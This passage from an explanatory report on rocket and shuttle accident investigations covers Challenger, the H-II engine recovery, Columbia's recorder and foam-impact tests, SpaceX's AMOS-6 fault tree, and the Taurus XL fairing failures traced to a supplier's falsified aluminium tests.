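The third decimal place in these times is also doubtful. The photo team timed the first flame at 58.762 seconds and the main report at 58.788, a difference of about one frame at 40 frames a second. A difference that small hardly matters for the flame, but it matters more in the final second, when the main report puts the hydrogen tank's failure at 73.124 seconds and the failure of the structure above it at 73.137. The long-range cameras ran at 30 to 70 frames a second, so a single camera could barely separate two events 13 milliseconds apart.

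Film can also produce false leads. Three bright flashes appeared behind the right wing 45 seconds into Challenger's flight, but the analysts dismissed them because similar flashes had appeared on other flights. They also searched film of earlier launches for smoke like that seen on Challenger and found none. Without film from normal launches, they could not have known that the smoke was unusual and the flashes were not.

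The clear weather on 28 January also helped. The photo team thought that if the launch had been at night or under cloud, the investigation would have taken much longer and might never have reached such clear conclusions. The team recommended that NASA launch only in good visibility until the redesigned hardware was proven.

### What the recovered metal showed

A salvage team recovered parts of both sides of the failed joint from the Atlantic. The parts had large holes burnt through them between 291 and 318 degrees, a span of nearly 90 centimetres. The photo team's appendix gives a slightly narrower span of 294 to 316 degrees, but the film's estimate of 305 degrees is in the middle of both. The wider span covers 27 of the joint's 360 degrees, so a random guess at the position on the correct joint would have had less than an 8 per cent chance of falling within it.

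The appearance of a broken surface helps metallurgists tell what caused a failure from later damage. Metal that breaks under a single large force usually has a rough surface with a raised lip at the edge. Challenger's three main engines had breaks of this kind, which the Rogers Commission attributed to the engines hitting the sea. The commission found no defect in the metal from before the accident.

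The same method corrected the impression that the orbiter had exploded. Salvage crews recovered about 30 per cent of it. Outside the engines, every broken piece the investigators examined had failed from overload and showed no internal burning or explosion marks. The Commission concluded that the air rushing past had torn the orbiter apart once it lost the external tank.

Wreckage was especially useful for ruling out possible causes. Searchers recovered most of the external tank's self-destruct charges, and none of those had exploded, which was evidence against the theory that they had gone off by accident. Searchers also brought up unburnt pieces of propellant from the rocket stage attached to the satellite in the cargo bay, which was evidence against the stage having ignited too early.

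The engines' computers had been on the sea floor for nearly four weeks. Two were badly corroded when they were recovered, and one of those had split open. Technicians rinsed the memory units in purified water, dried them and read the data. One engine had started to shut itself down, and the other was within 20 milliseconds of doing so when its computer stopped. Shutting down was the correct response to running out of hydrogen, and this supported the Commission's view that the engines had reacted to the accident and had not caused it.

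Investigators could not tell from the recovered joint why the seal had failed, because the gas had burnt away the part of the rubber that failed. The Commission considered several possible causes, including the cold, damage during assembly and metal slivers on the O-rings. Any of these could have produced the same hole, so investigators had to compare them by testing new hardware.

### An engine from 3,000 metres down

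Burnt metal tends to lose the evidence of how it failed, but a clean break can preserve much of it. Japan's space agency NASDA relied on this after an H-II rocket failed on 15 November 1999. The first-stage engine stopped about four minutes after launch, and the rocket fell into the Pacific.

Investigators first suspected a cracked weld in a pipe that carried liquid hydrogen to the engine, according to Aviation Week's *Broken Blade*. A crack in the pipe or a failure in the pump would have starved the engine of hydrogen, so the telemetry would probably have looked similar either way. The agency decided to look for the engine.

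The flight path narrowed the search for the 3.4-metre engine to an area 26 kilometres long and 3.3 kilometres wide, in water about 3,000 metres deep. Japanese marine scientists needed three cruises to find it, starting with a sonar map of the sea floor. According to SpaceRef's *H-II Launch Vehicle No.8 LE-7 engine recovery plan*, a remotely operated vehicle would attach a rope to the engine and a winch would lift it. NASDA's *State of Work to Recover the First-Stage Engine* (2000) reports that the salvage ship had the engine on board at 9 a.m. on 23 January 2000, about fifteen hours after starting work.

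The wreckage led the experts to blame a broken blade instead of the weld, according to Aviation Week's *Japan believes broken turbine blade caused most recent H-2 launch failure*. The blade came from the inducer, a screw-shaped part that draws liquid hydrogen into the pump. It had broken through metal fatigue, as a crack grew a little each time the blade vibrated until the remaining metal gave way.

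Fatigue leaves a record that an overload break does not. Each vibration can push the crack forward by a tiny step and leave a ridge on the surface, like a growth ring in a tree. Engineers often describe the size of the step, s, with this formula:

s = C × (Y × Δσ × √(πa))^m

Δσ is the stress range in each vibration, a is the length of the crack at that point, and Y depends on the shape of the part. C and m are properties of the metal that a laboratory can measure. If a metallurgist knows the spacing of the ridges and the length of the crack, the formula gives the stress range. The exponent m is often about 3, so doubling the stress range makes the ridges eight times as far apart.

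The Japanese investigators estimated from the broken surface that the blade had undergone a stress range of 550 to 650 megapascals. They calculated that the sources of vibration they could identify would together have produced only about 400. They could not explain why the vibration was so strong or establish exactly where it came from. The engineers did know which part had broken and that vibration had broken it, and they redesigned the pump inlet to reduce the vibration. Obenschain's board, whose wreckage stayed on the sea floor near Antarctica, did not establish which part had failed or why.

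### Columbia's foam strike

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam about 60 centimetres long and weighing less than a kilogram broke off the external tank and hit the left wing. The thin air slowed the loose foam sharply while the shuttle kept accelerating, so the wing ran into the foam at more than 200 metres per second.

NASA's analysts found the strike on the launch film the next day. The film shows the foam disappearing beneath the left wing and a cloud of pale fragments coming out behind. It could not show whether the foam had made a hole, mainly because the foam hit the lower part of the wing's leading edge, which the wing itself hid from the cameras with the most useful views. At 50 frames a second, the foam moved nearly 5 metres between pictures, but a faster camera would not have solved the problem, because even a frame at the exact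 moment of impact would have shown the top of the wing.

Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which might have shown the damage, but NASA's managers did not obtain any. Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February while returning to Earth with seven people on board.

### What reached the ground

The shuttle's re-entry began at about 8:44 in the morning, Florida time. The data sent to the ground first showed unusual heating at 8:52:17, when the temperature rose slightly in a brake line inside the left wheel well, which holds the landing gear. Within about a minute and a half, readings from four temperature sensors at the back of the left wing had dropped to the bottom of their scales. Controllers lost the signal just after 8:59.

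These readings placed the trouble in the left wing but allowed several explanations. Hot gas could have entered through a hole in the leading edge and spread back to the wheel well, or it could have entered through the wheel well itself, perhaps around the landing gear door. *Recovery of the Space Shuttle Columbia Avionics*, NASA engineer Hames's account of the salvaged electronics, describes the telemetry as inconclusive and says it could not confirm that the foam strike had played any part.

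*Data Review and Timeline Reconstruction Report* (McCormack, Camp and Seriale-Grush, 2003) describes how investigators recovered a 32-second stretch of Columbia's transmission that NASA's computers had rejected because it contained too many errors. It held about 7 seconds of usable data, split by a 25-second gap. The investigators also used videos of the re-entry that people had recorded across the western United States. About 25 of the more than 140 videos had good views of pieces coming off the shuttle. Some of these pieces fell well before Columbia reached Texas.

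The team's rule was to list abnormal events in a timeline without explaining them. Other groups then worked out the causes. The timeline went through 19 revisions, and separating the two jobs probably made it easier to revise, because nobody had built a favourite theory into it.

### The recorder

Columbia was the first shuttle to fly in space, and NASA had fitted it with extra instruments for its test flights. The sensors fed a tape recorder called the Orbiter Experiments recorder, which was still on board more than twenty years later. According to Hames, the other orbiters carried similar instruments, but Columbia had the most sensors. The recorder did not transmit its data, so engineers could read it only after the shuttle landed.

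Searchers combed a strip of land about 10 miles wide and 220 miles long, and found the recorder in eastern Texas in March. It was badly damaged inside, although from the outside it looked in good condition apart from a missing front panel. Hot gas had entered through the front, melted solder and burnt through the tape, and the crushed case had bent the reels. Tight winding had protected most of the tape, and heat and water had damaged only 73 of the about 1,400 metres that held data.

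Technicians dabbed small parts of the tape with a fluid containing iron oxide particles to make the magnetic pattern visible, then used a microscope to find where the recording ended. They washed the tape twice in purified water, dried it, wound it onto a new reel by hand and played it back. Hames reports that they recovered all the flight data.

The search teams also found Columbia's GPS receiver, whose batteries had preserved its memory. Some of the stored values were clearly wrong. Ground stations around the world keep copies of the orbital data that GPS satellites broadcast, so engineers could compare the receiver's copy with a correct one bit by bit. All the errors were on two data lines that a splash of melted solder had joined. When the engineers removed the solder, the values were correct. The receiver had stored its last position about 40 seconds after the last one in the normal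 telemetry.

Columbia's tape held readings from 721 sensors across the orbiter, including 143 in the left wing, where the telemetry covered only 11. The extra readings let investigators examine the wing's leading edge, for which there was almost no telemetry. The edge consisted of 22 curved carbon panels that protected an aluminium beam called the spar. At 8:48:39, a strain gauge on the spar behind panel 9 began to give higher readings than on earlier re-entries, and the spar then began to heat up. Hot gas was therefore already entering through the hole more than three and a half minutes before the first unusual reading reached the ground.

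The tape also covered the launch, when an accelerometer picked up a disturbance near where the foam had hit. Investigators compared the spar temperatures during both launch and re-entry with a computer model of a wing with a ten-inch hole.

*Qualification and Interpretation of Sensor Data from STS-107* (2003), which the engineer R. B. Darling wrote for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, reports that 55 of the 181 pressure sensors recorded on Columbia's tape had gone bad before launch. Their makers gave them a shelf life of ten years, and Columbia was more than twenty-two years old. Darling warned against basing a new theory on a tiny change in one sensor's readings, and wanted investigators to test every theory against all of the sensors together.

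### Reading the burnt wires

Most of the sensors in the damaged part of the wing stopped working before the orbiter broke up, and investigators learned more from how the sensors failed than they could have from a few more temperature readings.

A common type of thermometer on the shuttle was a strip of platinum whose resistance is 100 ohms at 0 °C and rises by about 0.39 ohms per degree, so 295 ohms means 500 °C. If a fire cuts one of the sensor's two wires, no current flows, the resistance appears enormous and the reading jumps to the top of the scale. If a fire chars the insulation so that the wires touch, the current bypasses the sensor, the resistance drops to almost nothing and the reading falls to the bottom. By the same formula, zero resistance would mean about −256 °C, which is impossible in a burning wing, so an investigator can tell that the wire has failed. The sensor may be undamaged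 and several metres from the fire.

Thermocouple failures are easier to misread. Darling explains that if a thermocouple's two wires touch somewhere behind the joint, it measures the temperature at that point instead. The reading could look reasonable but come from the wrong part of the wing.

The wires from many of the left wing's sensors ran in bundles along the back of the spar. Suppose sensors P and Q are five metres apart but their wires share a bundle, while sensor R is next to P but its wire takes another route. If P and Q fail in the same second and R keeps working, the fire is somewhere along the shared bundle, not at P. With several bundles at different heights, the order in which they fail shows where the fire broke through and which way it spread.

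Columbia's engineers had drawings of where each wire ran and a tape that showed when each sensor failed. The first wires behind the spar burnt through at about 8:52, within seconds of the rise in the brake line temperature. The hot gas had evidently taken several minutes to get through the spar, then cut the wire bundles behind panel 8 and spread through the wing towards the wheel well. People on the ground saw the brake line temperature rise first because the line was one of the few places on the gas's route with a sensor on the radio link. If the gas had entered through the wheel well, as one theory held, the failures would have happened in a different order.

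### Slag on panels 8 and 9

Investigators used the debris to check the sensor evidence without relying on any instrument. Searchers recovered about 70,000 pieces, 37 per cent of Columbia by weight, and engineers laid them out on a hangar floor in Florida according to their original positions on the shuttle. Pieces of the left wing tended to land farther west than pieces of the right wing. Because the shuttle was flying east, the left wing must have started to come apart first.

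The best evidence was on the left wing's leading edge. Molten metal had splashed onto the inside of the carbon panels and hardened into slag, which was thickest around panels 8 and 9. Some of the broken pieces there had edges worn as thin as knives. Burnt panels alone would have proved little, because everything on board had gone through a fiery break-up. But the right wing's panels had been through the same break-up and had far less slag.

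The slag also had layers, with the oldest next to the panel. Chemists found that the first layers came from the heat-resistant insulation in front of the spar, and that the spar's aluminium appeared only in the later ones. Aluminium melts at a much lower temperature than the metal foil around the insulation, so if the spar had burnt from behind, aluminium should have reached the panels early. The order fits a jet of gas that came in through the front of the wing, destroyed the insulation and then melted the spar. This agrees with the recorder's sequence of strain, heat and broken wires.

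Nobody found panel 8 in one piece, so investigators could not examine the hole. They concluded that it was in the lower half of the panel, based on the launch film of the foam strike, the slag and the burnt wires. They had not yet shown that a light piece of foam could break a carbon panel, and many NASA engineers doubted it until a test the following summer.

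## Fault trees and tests that reproduce the failure

Columbia's investigators suspected the piece of foam but had no proof that it could break a wing panel. Investigators often find that their records leave one or a few causes that would explain everything, but that nobody has ever seen such a cause do that kind of damage. They then try to reproduce the damage on the ground.

### Closing the branches

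Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1961 to assess the safety of the launch control system for the Minuteman nuclear missile, according to *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*. In a safety study like theirs, analysts estimate the probability of each basic fault, then work up the tree to calculate how likely the accident at the top is. They multiply the probabilities at AND gates and, if they are small, add them at OR gates. After an accident, investigators use the tree as a list of possible causes.

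The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA divided a long list of possible faults among seven teams, one for each of the shuttle's six major components and one for faults that involved several components at once. There were two possible explanations for the break-up. Either damage had left the orbiter unable to hold its position in the airflow, or the control system had steered an undamaged orbiter to an angle it could not survive. Telemetry strongly suggested that the control system had worked properly, so the teams put most of their effort into the damage.

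Investigators call a branch closed when they have ruled it out and open when the evidence is inconclusive. As with Challenger, they closed many of Columbia's branches using intact wreckage and normal telemetry. The seven trees had 1,560 elements in total, and 168 were still open when the Board published its report. The Board classed 10 of these as likely contributors, 12 as possible and 146 as unlikely.

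The external tank accounted for 135 of the 146 unlikely elements. The tank burns up after every launch, so nobody could examine it, which probably explains why so many of its branches stayed open. The Board also warned that some elements would never close. For example, it could not completely rule out that unusually heavy rain at the launch site before Columbia flew had weakened the foam, although experiments showed that the foam did not tend to absorb rain.

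Investigators also found a danger that probably played no part in the accident. Explosive charges break the bolts that hold the boosters to the tank, and a device called a bolt catcher traps half of each of the largest bolts. The Board considered whether a catcher had failed and thrown metal at the wing. The catchers should have withstood about 68,000 pounds of force, but every one that investigators tested failed well below that. One failed at 44,000 pounds, slightly less than the 46,000 that a breaking bolt exerts. NASA had been relying on 24-year-old tests of a different design.

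### Ninety-three milliseconds

SpaceX had much less time to examine when it drew its fault tree for the AMOS-6 explosion. Davis (2016), writing for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, quoted SpaceX's statement that the failure began around the upper stage's oxygen tank at about 9:07 a.m. on 1 September 2016, while crews were loading propellant. Everyone had left the pad, as the rules required, and nobody was hurt.

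The next day SpaceX estimated that the relevant data covered 35 to 55 milliseconds, in a statement reproduced in SpaceRef's *SpaceX AMOS-6 Anomaly Update 2 September 2016* (2016). SpaceRef's *SpaceX AMOS-6 Anomaly Update 23 September 2016* (2016) gives the company's revised figure of 93 milliseconds. SpaceX did not explain the change, but closer study may well have turned up an earlier odd reading, and the earliest reading is the most useful for finding a cause.

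Ordinary video takes 30 frames a second, so a camera would have caught about three frames in that time. Those frames would have shown only the outside of the stage, but the trouble had started inside a tank. At an illustrative rate of 100 readings a second, each telemetry channel would have recorded about nine readings.

Besides the telemetry and video, the investigators had the wreckage and data from the pad cables. Teams collected most of the debris, then photographed, labelled and catalogued it in a hangar. By 23 September the data and debris suggested a large breach in the helium system inside the upper stage's oxygen tank.

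SpaceX had already used its fault tree to rule out a connection to the 2015 CRS-7 accident. Fortune (2016) pointed out that the two failures sounded alike, since SpaceX had blamed both on the helium system. But the suspect in 2015 was a strut that held down a helium vessel, rather than a vessel itself, as in 2016.

SpaceX also investigated sabotage and suggested to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its video and audio might indicate a crime. The journalist Eric Berger later obtained the FAA's reply. The theory was that a sniper had fired from the roof of a building about a mile away, which belonged to a rival company, United Launch Alliance. SpaceX pursued it for about a month, according to Gizmodo, and Futurism reports that its engineers shot at tanks themselves. Such a test could show that a bullet can burst a tank, but not that anyone had shot at the rocket. The FAA concluded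 that no gunman was involved, and the FBI's Tampa office found no foul play.

### Bursting helium vessels in Texas

By late October the team suspected one particular helium vessel of the three in the tank. According to Spaceflight101's *SpaceX progresses toward Root Cause of Falcon 9 Explosion*, the team could not establish from telemetry and debris how the vessel had failed, because the structure, the tank materials and the very cold fluids affected one another during loading.

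The loading procedure was fairly new. SpaceX had begun to chill its liquid oxygen well below the boiling point to make it denser, so that more fit in the tank. According to Spaceflight101, crews started loading the upper stage's oxygen 19.5 minutes before launch and its helium just over 13 minutes before. On the previous version of the rocket, fuelling had begun more than three hours before launch. The explosion came about eight minutes before the planned engine firing. If the test followed the launch schedule, the helium had been flowing for about five minutes.

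SpaceX investigated the problem at its test site in McGregor, Texas. In SpaceRef's *SpaceX AMOS-6 Anomaly Update 28 October 2016* (2016), the company announced that it could make a vessel fail "entirely through helium loading conditions", mainly the temperature and pressure of the helium, but that it had not yet confirmed the root cause. It was right to make this distinction, because it knew that loading helium in a certain way could destroy a vessel, but not exactly how, or whether the same thing had happened in Florida.

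The wreckage helped with both questions. The aluminium liners of the recovered vessels had buckled, leaving pockets between the liner and the carbon wrapping. In SpaceX's final account, published by SpaceRef in January 2017, the failure begins when liquid oxygen pools in a pocket under the wrapping. As the crew pumps in helium, the rising pressure can trap the oxygen there. Then a fibre breaks, or two surfaces rub together, and the oxygen and carbon ignite. The vessel bursts and releases its helium into the tank.

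Very cold helium makes this more likely. Oxygen freezes at −219 °C, but helium stays a gas down to −269 °C, so it can be cold enough to freeze the oxygen in the pocket. SpaceX found that its helium had been that cold. Frozen oxygen is harder to squeeze out than liquid oxygen, and SpaceX judged that it also made ignition by friction more likely.

SpaceX did not explain why the liners had buckled. An expert interviewed for The Planetary Society's *SpaceX is ready to fly rockets again* (2017) suspected that the aluminium had shrunk more than expected compared with the carbon. Aluminium shrinks by about 0.4 per cent when it cools from room temperature to the temperature of liquid oxygen, while carbon fibre hardly shrinks along its length. A liner 60 centimetres across therefore becomes about 2.4 millimetres narrower, enough to leave a gap of more than a millimetre all the way round until the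 helium pressure pushes it out again.

The investigators did not find that buckles alone could burst a vessel, which suggests that the tree needs an AND gate here, with a buckle, oxygen in the buckle and something to ignite it. Several versions of that combination remained credible. SpaceX never chose between them and described the trapped oxygen only as the "likely" cause. A fire that starts under a carbon wrapping probably destroys the spot where it started, so the debris may not have contained evidence of which version occurred.

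SpaceX's remedy did not depend on the answer. It changed the arrangement of the vessels so that it could load warmer helium, and returned to an earlier loading procedure that had worked in more than 700 vessel loads. Over the longer term, it planned to redesign the vessels so that they would not buckle.

The 700 successes alone can't exclude a risk of about one in 234 per vessel, or one in 78 for a tank with three vessels. If a procedure has a probability p of bursting a vessel each time, the chance of 700 loads without a failure is (1 − p)^700, which is still 5 per cent for p = 1/234. SpaceX had a stronger case for flying because it also had an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the older procedure avoided the conditions involved.

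The Falcon 9 flew again on 14 January 2017. SpaceX later agreed with NASA to redesign the pressure vessel to reduce the risk on crewed flights, according to *Safety Panel Raises Concerns about SpaceX Falcon 9 Pressure Vessel*, a news report from January 2018.

### Firing foam at a wing

In the Columbia investigation, NASA's own engineers disputed the test conditions. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the external tank, insisted that the foam could have been no larger than 855 cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the evidence against this was overwhelming. NASA also still relied on Crater, a formula based on Apollo-era data, which its engineers had used during the flight to conclude that the foam strike was harmless. The Board had planned only to oversee the tests, but the dispute led it to set the requirements itself.

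The tests took place at the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio, Texas, with a compressed-nitrogen gun that the institute had used to study bird strikes on aircraft. Technicians fitted it with a 35-foot rectangular barrel and cut blocks from the same type of foam that hit Columbia. Each block measured 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches, or about 1,200 cubic inches, and weighed 1.67 pounds (0.76 kilograms). Cameras filmed the impacts at 2,000 to 7,000 frames a second.

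Investigators first tested the landing gear door, which they had originally suspected. The foam would have hit the door at only about five degrees, and the tests did little damage to its heat-resistant tiles at any angle below 20 degrees. The wing's leading edge is curved, so foam would have struck it at a steeper angle. The foam's speed into the surface is its total speed times the sine of the angle. At 237 metres per second, that is about 21 metres per second at five degrees and 100 at 25 degrees. Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, the steeper impact drives about 24 times as much energy into the surface.

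The real panels were scarce, and so brittle that each could take only one shot, since hidden damage might affect a second. Engineers therefore practised on fibreglass panels before firing foam at carbon panel 6, which had flown 30 missions on the shuttle Discovery. The foam made a crack 5.5 inches long. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that several investigators had expected a large hole or a shattered panel. The Board thought the crack, if it did not grow, would probably not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious harm.

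On 7 July the testers fired a foam block at panel 8, a wing panel taken from the shuttle Atlantis, at 777 feet per second (the 237 metres per second used above). The block carried about as much energy as a one-tonne car at 24 kilometres an hour and left a hole 16 by 17 inches. *Foam impact test blows hole in shuttle wing panel* (Harwood, 2003) reports that onlookers gasped and that Scott Hubbard, the Board member in charge, admitted he was "very surprised". Warwick, who covered the test for an aviation magazine, also reported the testers' surprise.

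Harwood wrote that most engineers already believed the foam had contributed to the accident but had no proof. The Board was blunter in its summary, crediting the tests with countering "the lingering denial or discounting of the analytic evidence". Investigators had used the film, the recorder and the slag to place the damage at panel 8 well before July, so the test added little to what they knew about the hole's location. But it removed the main reason for doubting that foam had made the hole, which was the belief that foam was too light to break a carbon panel.

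The test did not exactly reproduce the accident. Hubbard called its conditions "average", which was fair for the foam's weight and speed. But investigators did not know exactly where the foam had struck, so they aimed at the point where their calculations predicted the highest loads. They also tilted the gun barrel by 30 degrees, which they had not done for panel 6, so that a full edge of the block would hit the panel. The fibreglass tests had shown that this increased the force. The test hole may also have been too big. Hubbard put Columbia's actual breach at about 10 inches across, as quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Foam called ‘smoking gun’ in space shuttle disaster*. He considered the 16-inch test hole roughly similar, but its area was more than three times as large.

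One unplanned result supported the match. Radar had tracked an unidentified object drifting away from Columbia on its second day in orbit. In the test, three large pieces of panel 8 ended up inside the wing, the biggest measuring 86 square inches. The Board thought a piece like this could have floated out through the hole as Columbia manoeuvred in space.

### What a reproduced failure proves

Reproducing a failure shows that the suspected cause can produce it under the test conditions. Investigators still need evidence that this cause was present when the rocket failed, and that nothing else caused the failure.

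Suppose two suspects remain after a tank bursts, a cracked valve and a blocked filter. On a test rig the cracked valve bursts the tank in eight tries out of ten, and the blocked filter in one out of ten. The valve looks guilty. But suppose inspection records show that one rocket in 10,000 has a cracked valve and one in 500 has a blocked filter. To compare them, investigators multiply how often each fault occurs by how often it bursts the tank:

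Cracked valve: 1/10,000 × 8/10 = 0.00008

Blocked filter: 1/500 × 1/10 = 0.0002

The filter is 2.5 times as likely to be the cause, even though it did much worse on the rig. For Columbia, the launch film provided the evidence needed for this calculation, since it showed foam hitting the wing. SpaceX had buckled liners from the wreckage, but no camera or sensor had shown the oxygen trapped under the wrapping.

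Failing to reproduce an accident is even harder to interpret. If a fault bursts a tank only one time in 20, the tank will survive all ten of ten tests about 60 per cent of the time. The test may also leave out something that mattered in flight. If Columbia's investigators had stopped testing after panel 6, they would have had a cracked panel and a strong argument that foam could not have destroyed the shuttle. The Board later noted that the panels beside panel 6 in that test were fibreglass, and that a set of real carbon panels might have suffered worse damage.

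Tests are most useful when investigators can compare the detailed results with the record. In the invented failure from the start of this report, either a helium leak or a short circuit raised the tank pressure to 4.5 bar in 0.4 seconds. If the gas above the liquid filled two cubic metres, heating it by the 100 degrees needed to reach that pressure would take about 750 kilojoules. If a short circuit released 30 kilowatts in a test, it would take 25 seconds to supply that heat, so engineers could rule out direct heating by the wire even without a thermometer reading. NASA's reviewers used the same reasoning to reject an oxygen geyser as the cause of the CRS-7 failure.

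However, the engineers should not rule out the wiring altogether. A short circuit could set fire to the wire's insulation, and a fire in oxygen can release heat much faster than the wire. If the test rig used bare wire, or nitrogen in place of oxygen for safety, the test could not have produced this fire. The tree needs another branch for burning insulation, and the engineers need another test.

Investigators usually choose words that leave room for these gaps. SpaceX wrote of "credible causes" for the AMOS-6 failure, and NASA used similar language about CRS-7. After the foam test, Hubbard called the strike "the most probable cause, the direct cause of the Columbia accident", which combines two claims of different strength. Seven weeks later the Board's final report dropped "probable" and stated that the foam had started the breach. By then the Board had the film, the sensor data, the debris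 and the test, but a reader who had seen only the test would have had good reason to keep "probable".

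## Failures that left little or no record

Columbia's investigators had several kinds of evidence that agreed. Other investigators have had no wreckage, and a few have had no data from the moment of failure. These investigations should have stalled if engineers can learn only from a record that distinguishes one possible cause from another. Two failures of the Taurus XL rocket come close to a controlled test of that idea, because the second rocket carried a sensor that the first lacked.

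### A fairing that stayed on

On 24 February 2009 a Taurus XL, built by the American company Orbital Sciences, lifted off from California with the Orbiting Carbon Observatory (OCO), a NASA satellite for measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide. Obenschain's board investigated this launch. The payload fairing should have dropped away about three minutes into the flight, but it stayed on.

The board had plenty of telemetry. NASA's *Overview of the Orbiting Carbon Observatory (OCO) Mishap Investigation Results* gives times showing that data arrived for more than 14 minutes after liftoff, until the transmitters switched off on command. The fairing carried microphones, thermometers and accelerometers. Each half also had a breakwire, a thin wire that snaps when two parts separate, interrupting an electrical circuit. All these sensors indicated that the fairing had not separated.

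The rocket's speed provided a separate check. It reached 7.2 kilometres per second, about 300 metres per second too slow for orbit. The speed a stage can add depends on how much of its weight is propellant:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Δv is the gain in speed, vₑ is the exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after the burn. Suppose the last stage and its satellite weigh 1,400 kilograms, including 800 kilograms of propellant, and the exhaust leaves at 2,800 metres per second. The stage gains about 2,370 metres per second. With a 150-kilogram fairing still attached, it gains only about 2,030. The board's full simulation of the Taurus with the fairing attached agreed well with the actual flight.

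The speed could not show why the fairing had stayed on, because the extra weight would have been the same whatever the cause. The two halves of the fairing meet along a pair of side rails, and a base ring fastens them to the rocket. The rails and the ring are frangible joints, lengths of aluminium designed to break. Each contains a steel tube with an explosive cord inside, held in a silicone rubber holder. When the cord fires, the tube swells and snaps the aluminium. Gas-driven pistons then push the two halves outwards on hinges.

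The board started with 133 possible causes on its fault tree and eliminated 129. It lacked the measurements needed to confirm or rule out each of the other four.

| Possible cause | Why the board could not rule it out |
|---|---|
| The base ring did not break all the way round | Orbital had incomplete information about the ring's aluminium |
| The electrical system supplied too little current to fire all the explosives | The current channel could not capture the peak |
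| The hot gas generator supplied too little pressure to the pistons | No reading confirmed the pressure |
| A detonating cord snagged on a side rail | The accelerometer data needed long analysis and might have been inconclusive |

The sensor and the radio link worked, but engineers had set the current channel's range too low for the board to tell whether the current had been sufficient. The board recommended changing the scale.

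### Repairs to the wrong parts

Shortly after the board reported, NASA and Orbital showed that neither the electrical system nor the cord had contributed to the failure, according to Obenschain. That left the base ring and the gas generator as possible causes. By the next launch, Orbital's managers had settled on a most probable cause. Clark (2011), in *Taurus rocket nose shroud dooms another NASA satellite*, quoted Ron Grabe, the head of the company's launch business, who placed it in the system that starts the separation.

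Orbital replaced the gas generator with a bottle of cold nitrogen, a design that had worked on all three flights of its Minotaur 4 rocket. Those flights were good evidence that the new system would work, but they gave no evidence about whether the old one had failed. Orbital also applied silicone to keep the cord from snagging and upgraded the electrical system and the explosives.

The board had also asked for aluminium with a traceable history in the side rails as well as the base ring, and for tests on samples from each batch. Of its recommendations, this came closest to the cause that NASA eventually identified.

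Aviation Week's *NASA Launched Glory Despite Open Component Questions* reports that NASA's engineering safety office had recommended grounding the rocket before the launch. SpaceNews quoted a manager at Orbital as telling reporters that the team had believed the launch carried "an acceptable level of risk".

### One more sensor

The next Taurus XL lifted off on 4 March 2011 with Glory, a NASA climate satellite. The fairing stayed on again, and the satellite fell into the southern Pacific. Universe Today quoted Joy Bretthauer, who ran the Glory programme at NASA headquarters, as saying afterwards, "We really thought we had it right".

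Glory's investigators had no wreckage either, but they had telemetry from a new pressure sensor, which Orbital had fitted to the nitrogen system to confirm that the system worked. NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results* reports that data from this sensor ruled out both the nitrogen system and the base ring as causes of the failure.

The overview does not explain how a pressure reading could show that the ring had broken, but it is probably because the gas loses pressure as it pushes the pistons out. If the gas fills 10 litres and the extending pistons add 2 litres, the pressure falls to about 83 per cent of its earlier value at constant temperature. If the ring holds the fairing shut, the pistons cannot move and the pressure stays higher. If the fairing opened at the bottom but stuck at the top, the pressure would differ from both of these values.

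The investigators compared the flight data with ground tests and models of how the structure would behave, and concluded that one side rail had failed to break near the nose of the rocket. They also found that the fairings on the two flights had ended up in similar positions, which suggests that a side rail had failed to break on OCO as well.

The two investigations are unusually easy to compare because the rocket, the type of fairing, the failure and the lack of wreckage were the same. OCO's board could not identify the part that had failed, while Glory's board identified the part and roughly where along it the failure occurred. The extra sensor explains much of this difference, although Glory's board also started with the results of the earlier inquiry.

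The Glory board still could not say why the rail had held. It mainly suspected the rubber holder, which might have slumped under the acceleration and vibration of launch so that the explosive no longer pushed evenly on the metal. It also could not rule out an undiscovered fault, because it found no evidence that anyone had done a detailed failure analysis of the joint. Engineers had tested the design mostly on small samples, and not always under flight conditions. The board gave limited telemetry and the missing hardware as the main reasons it could not find a root cause.

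### The aluminium supplier

On 30 April 2019, ten years after the loss of OCO, NASA announced that faulty aluminium in the side rail joints had caused both failures. The supplier, Sapa Profiles of Oregon, had falsified its test results. NASA put the loss at more than $700 million, though Gizmodo Australia quotes a figure above $997 million from the agency's more detailed summary.

The fraud lasted 19 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. Each test stretched a metal sample until it tore and measured the force. From about 1996, a plant manager had failing results altered by hand. From about 2002 to 2015, the supervisor of the testing laboratory had them altered on the computer. He also told employees to run the machines too fast or to cut the samples incorrectly. Customers then received certificates with passing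 numbers.

The handwritten changes raised results that were below the required minimum. Metal that weak could still keep a fairing shut, because softer aluminium often stretches further before it tears, and the explosive has to supply the energy for the stretching. The energy needed is roughly the strength multiplied by the stretch, so metal that is 10 per cent weaker but stretches 50 per cent further needs about 35 per cent more energy to break (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35). Thickness may also have mattered. Quartz's *Metal fraud cost NASA two satellites worth $700 million*, which draws on NASA's detailed summary, reports that the joints were probably too thick for the charge to break, a view NASA reached by testing samples of similar joints.

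The rails that flew are still on the sea floor, so nobody has tested them. Sapa admitted that it had falsified certificates and that its aluminium went into joints for NASA rockets. It disputes that the metal caused the two losses, and the settlement did not determine liability. NASA's case is still strong, because it rests on a known defect in the right part, two identical failures and tests on similar hardware. It is stronger for Glory, where the telemetry pointed to a side rail, than for OCO, where the link depends mostly on the resemblance between the flights.

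If NASA is right, the OCO board's four candidate causes did not include the true one. The first concerned the frangible joints but covered only the base ring, and the faulty metal was in the side rails. So the board had not "surrounded" the cause, as Obenschain believed it had, although one of its remedies, traceable aluminium, did extend to the side rails. But traceability relies on documents, and Sapa was forging them, so a forged certificate would have passed the check. Independent tests on the metal might have exposed the forgery.

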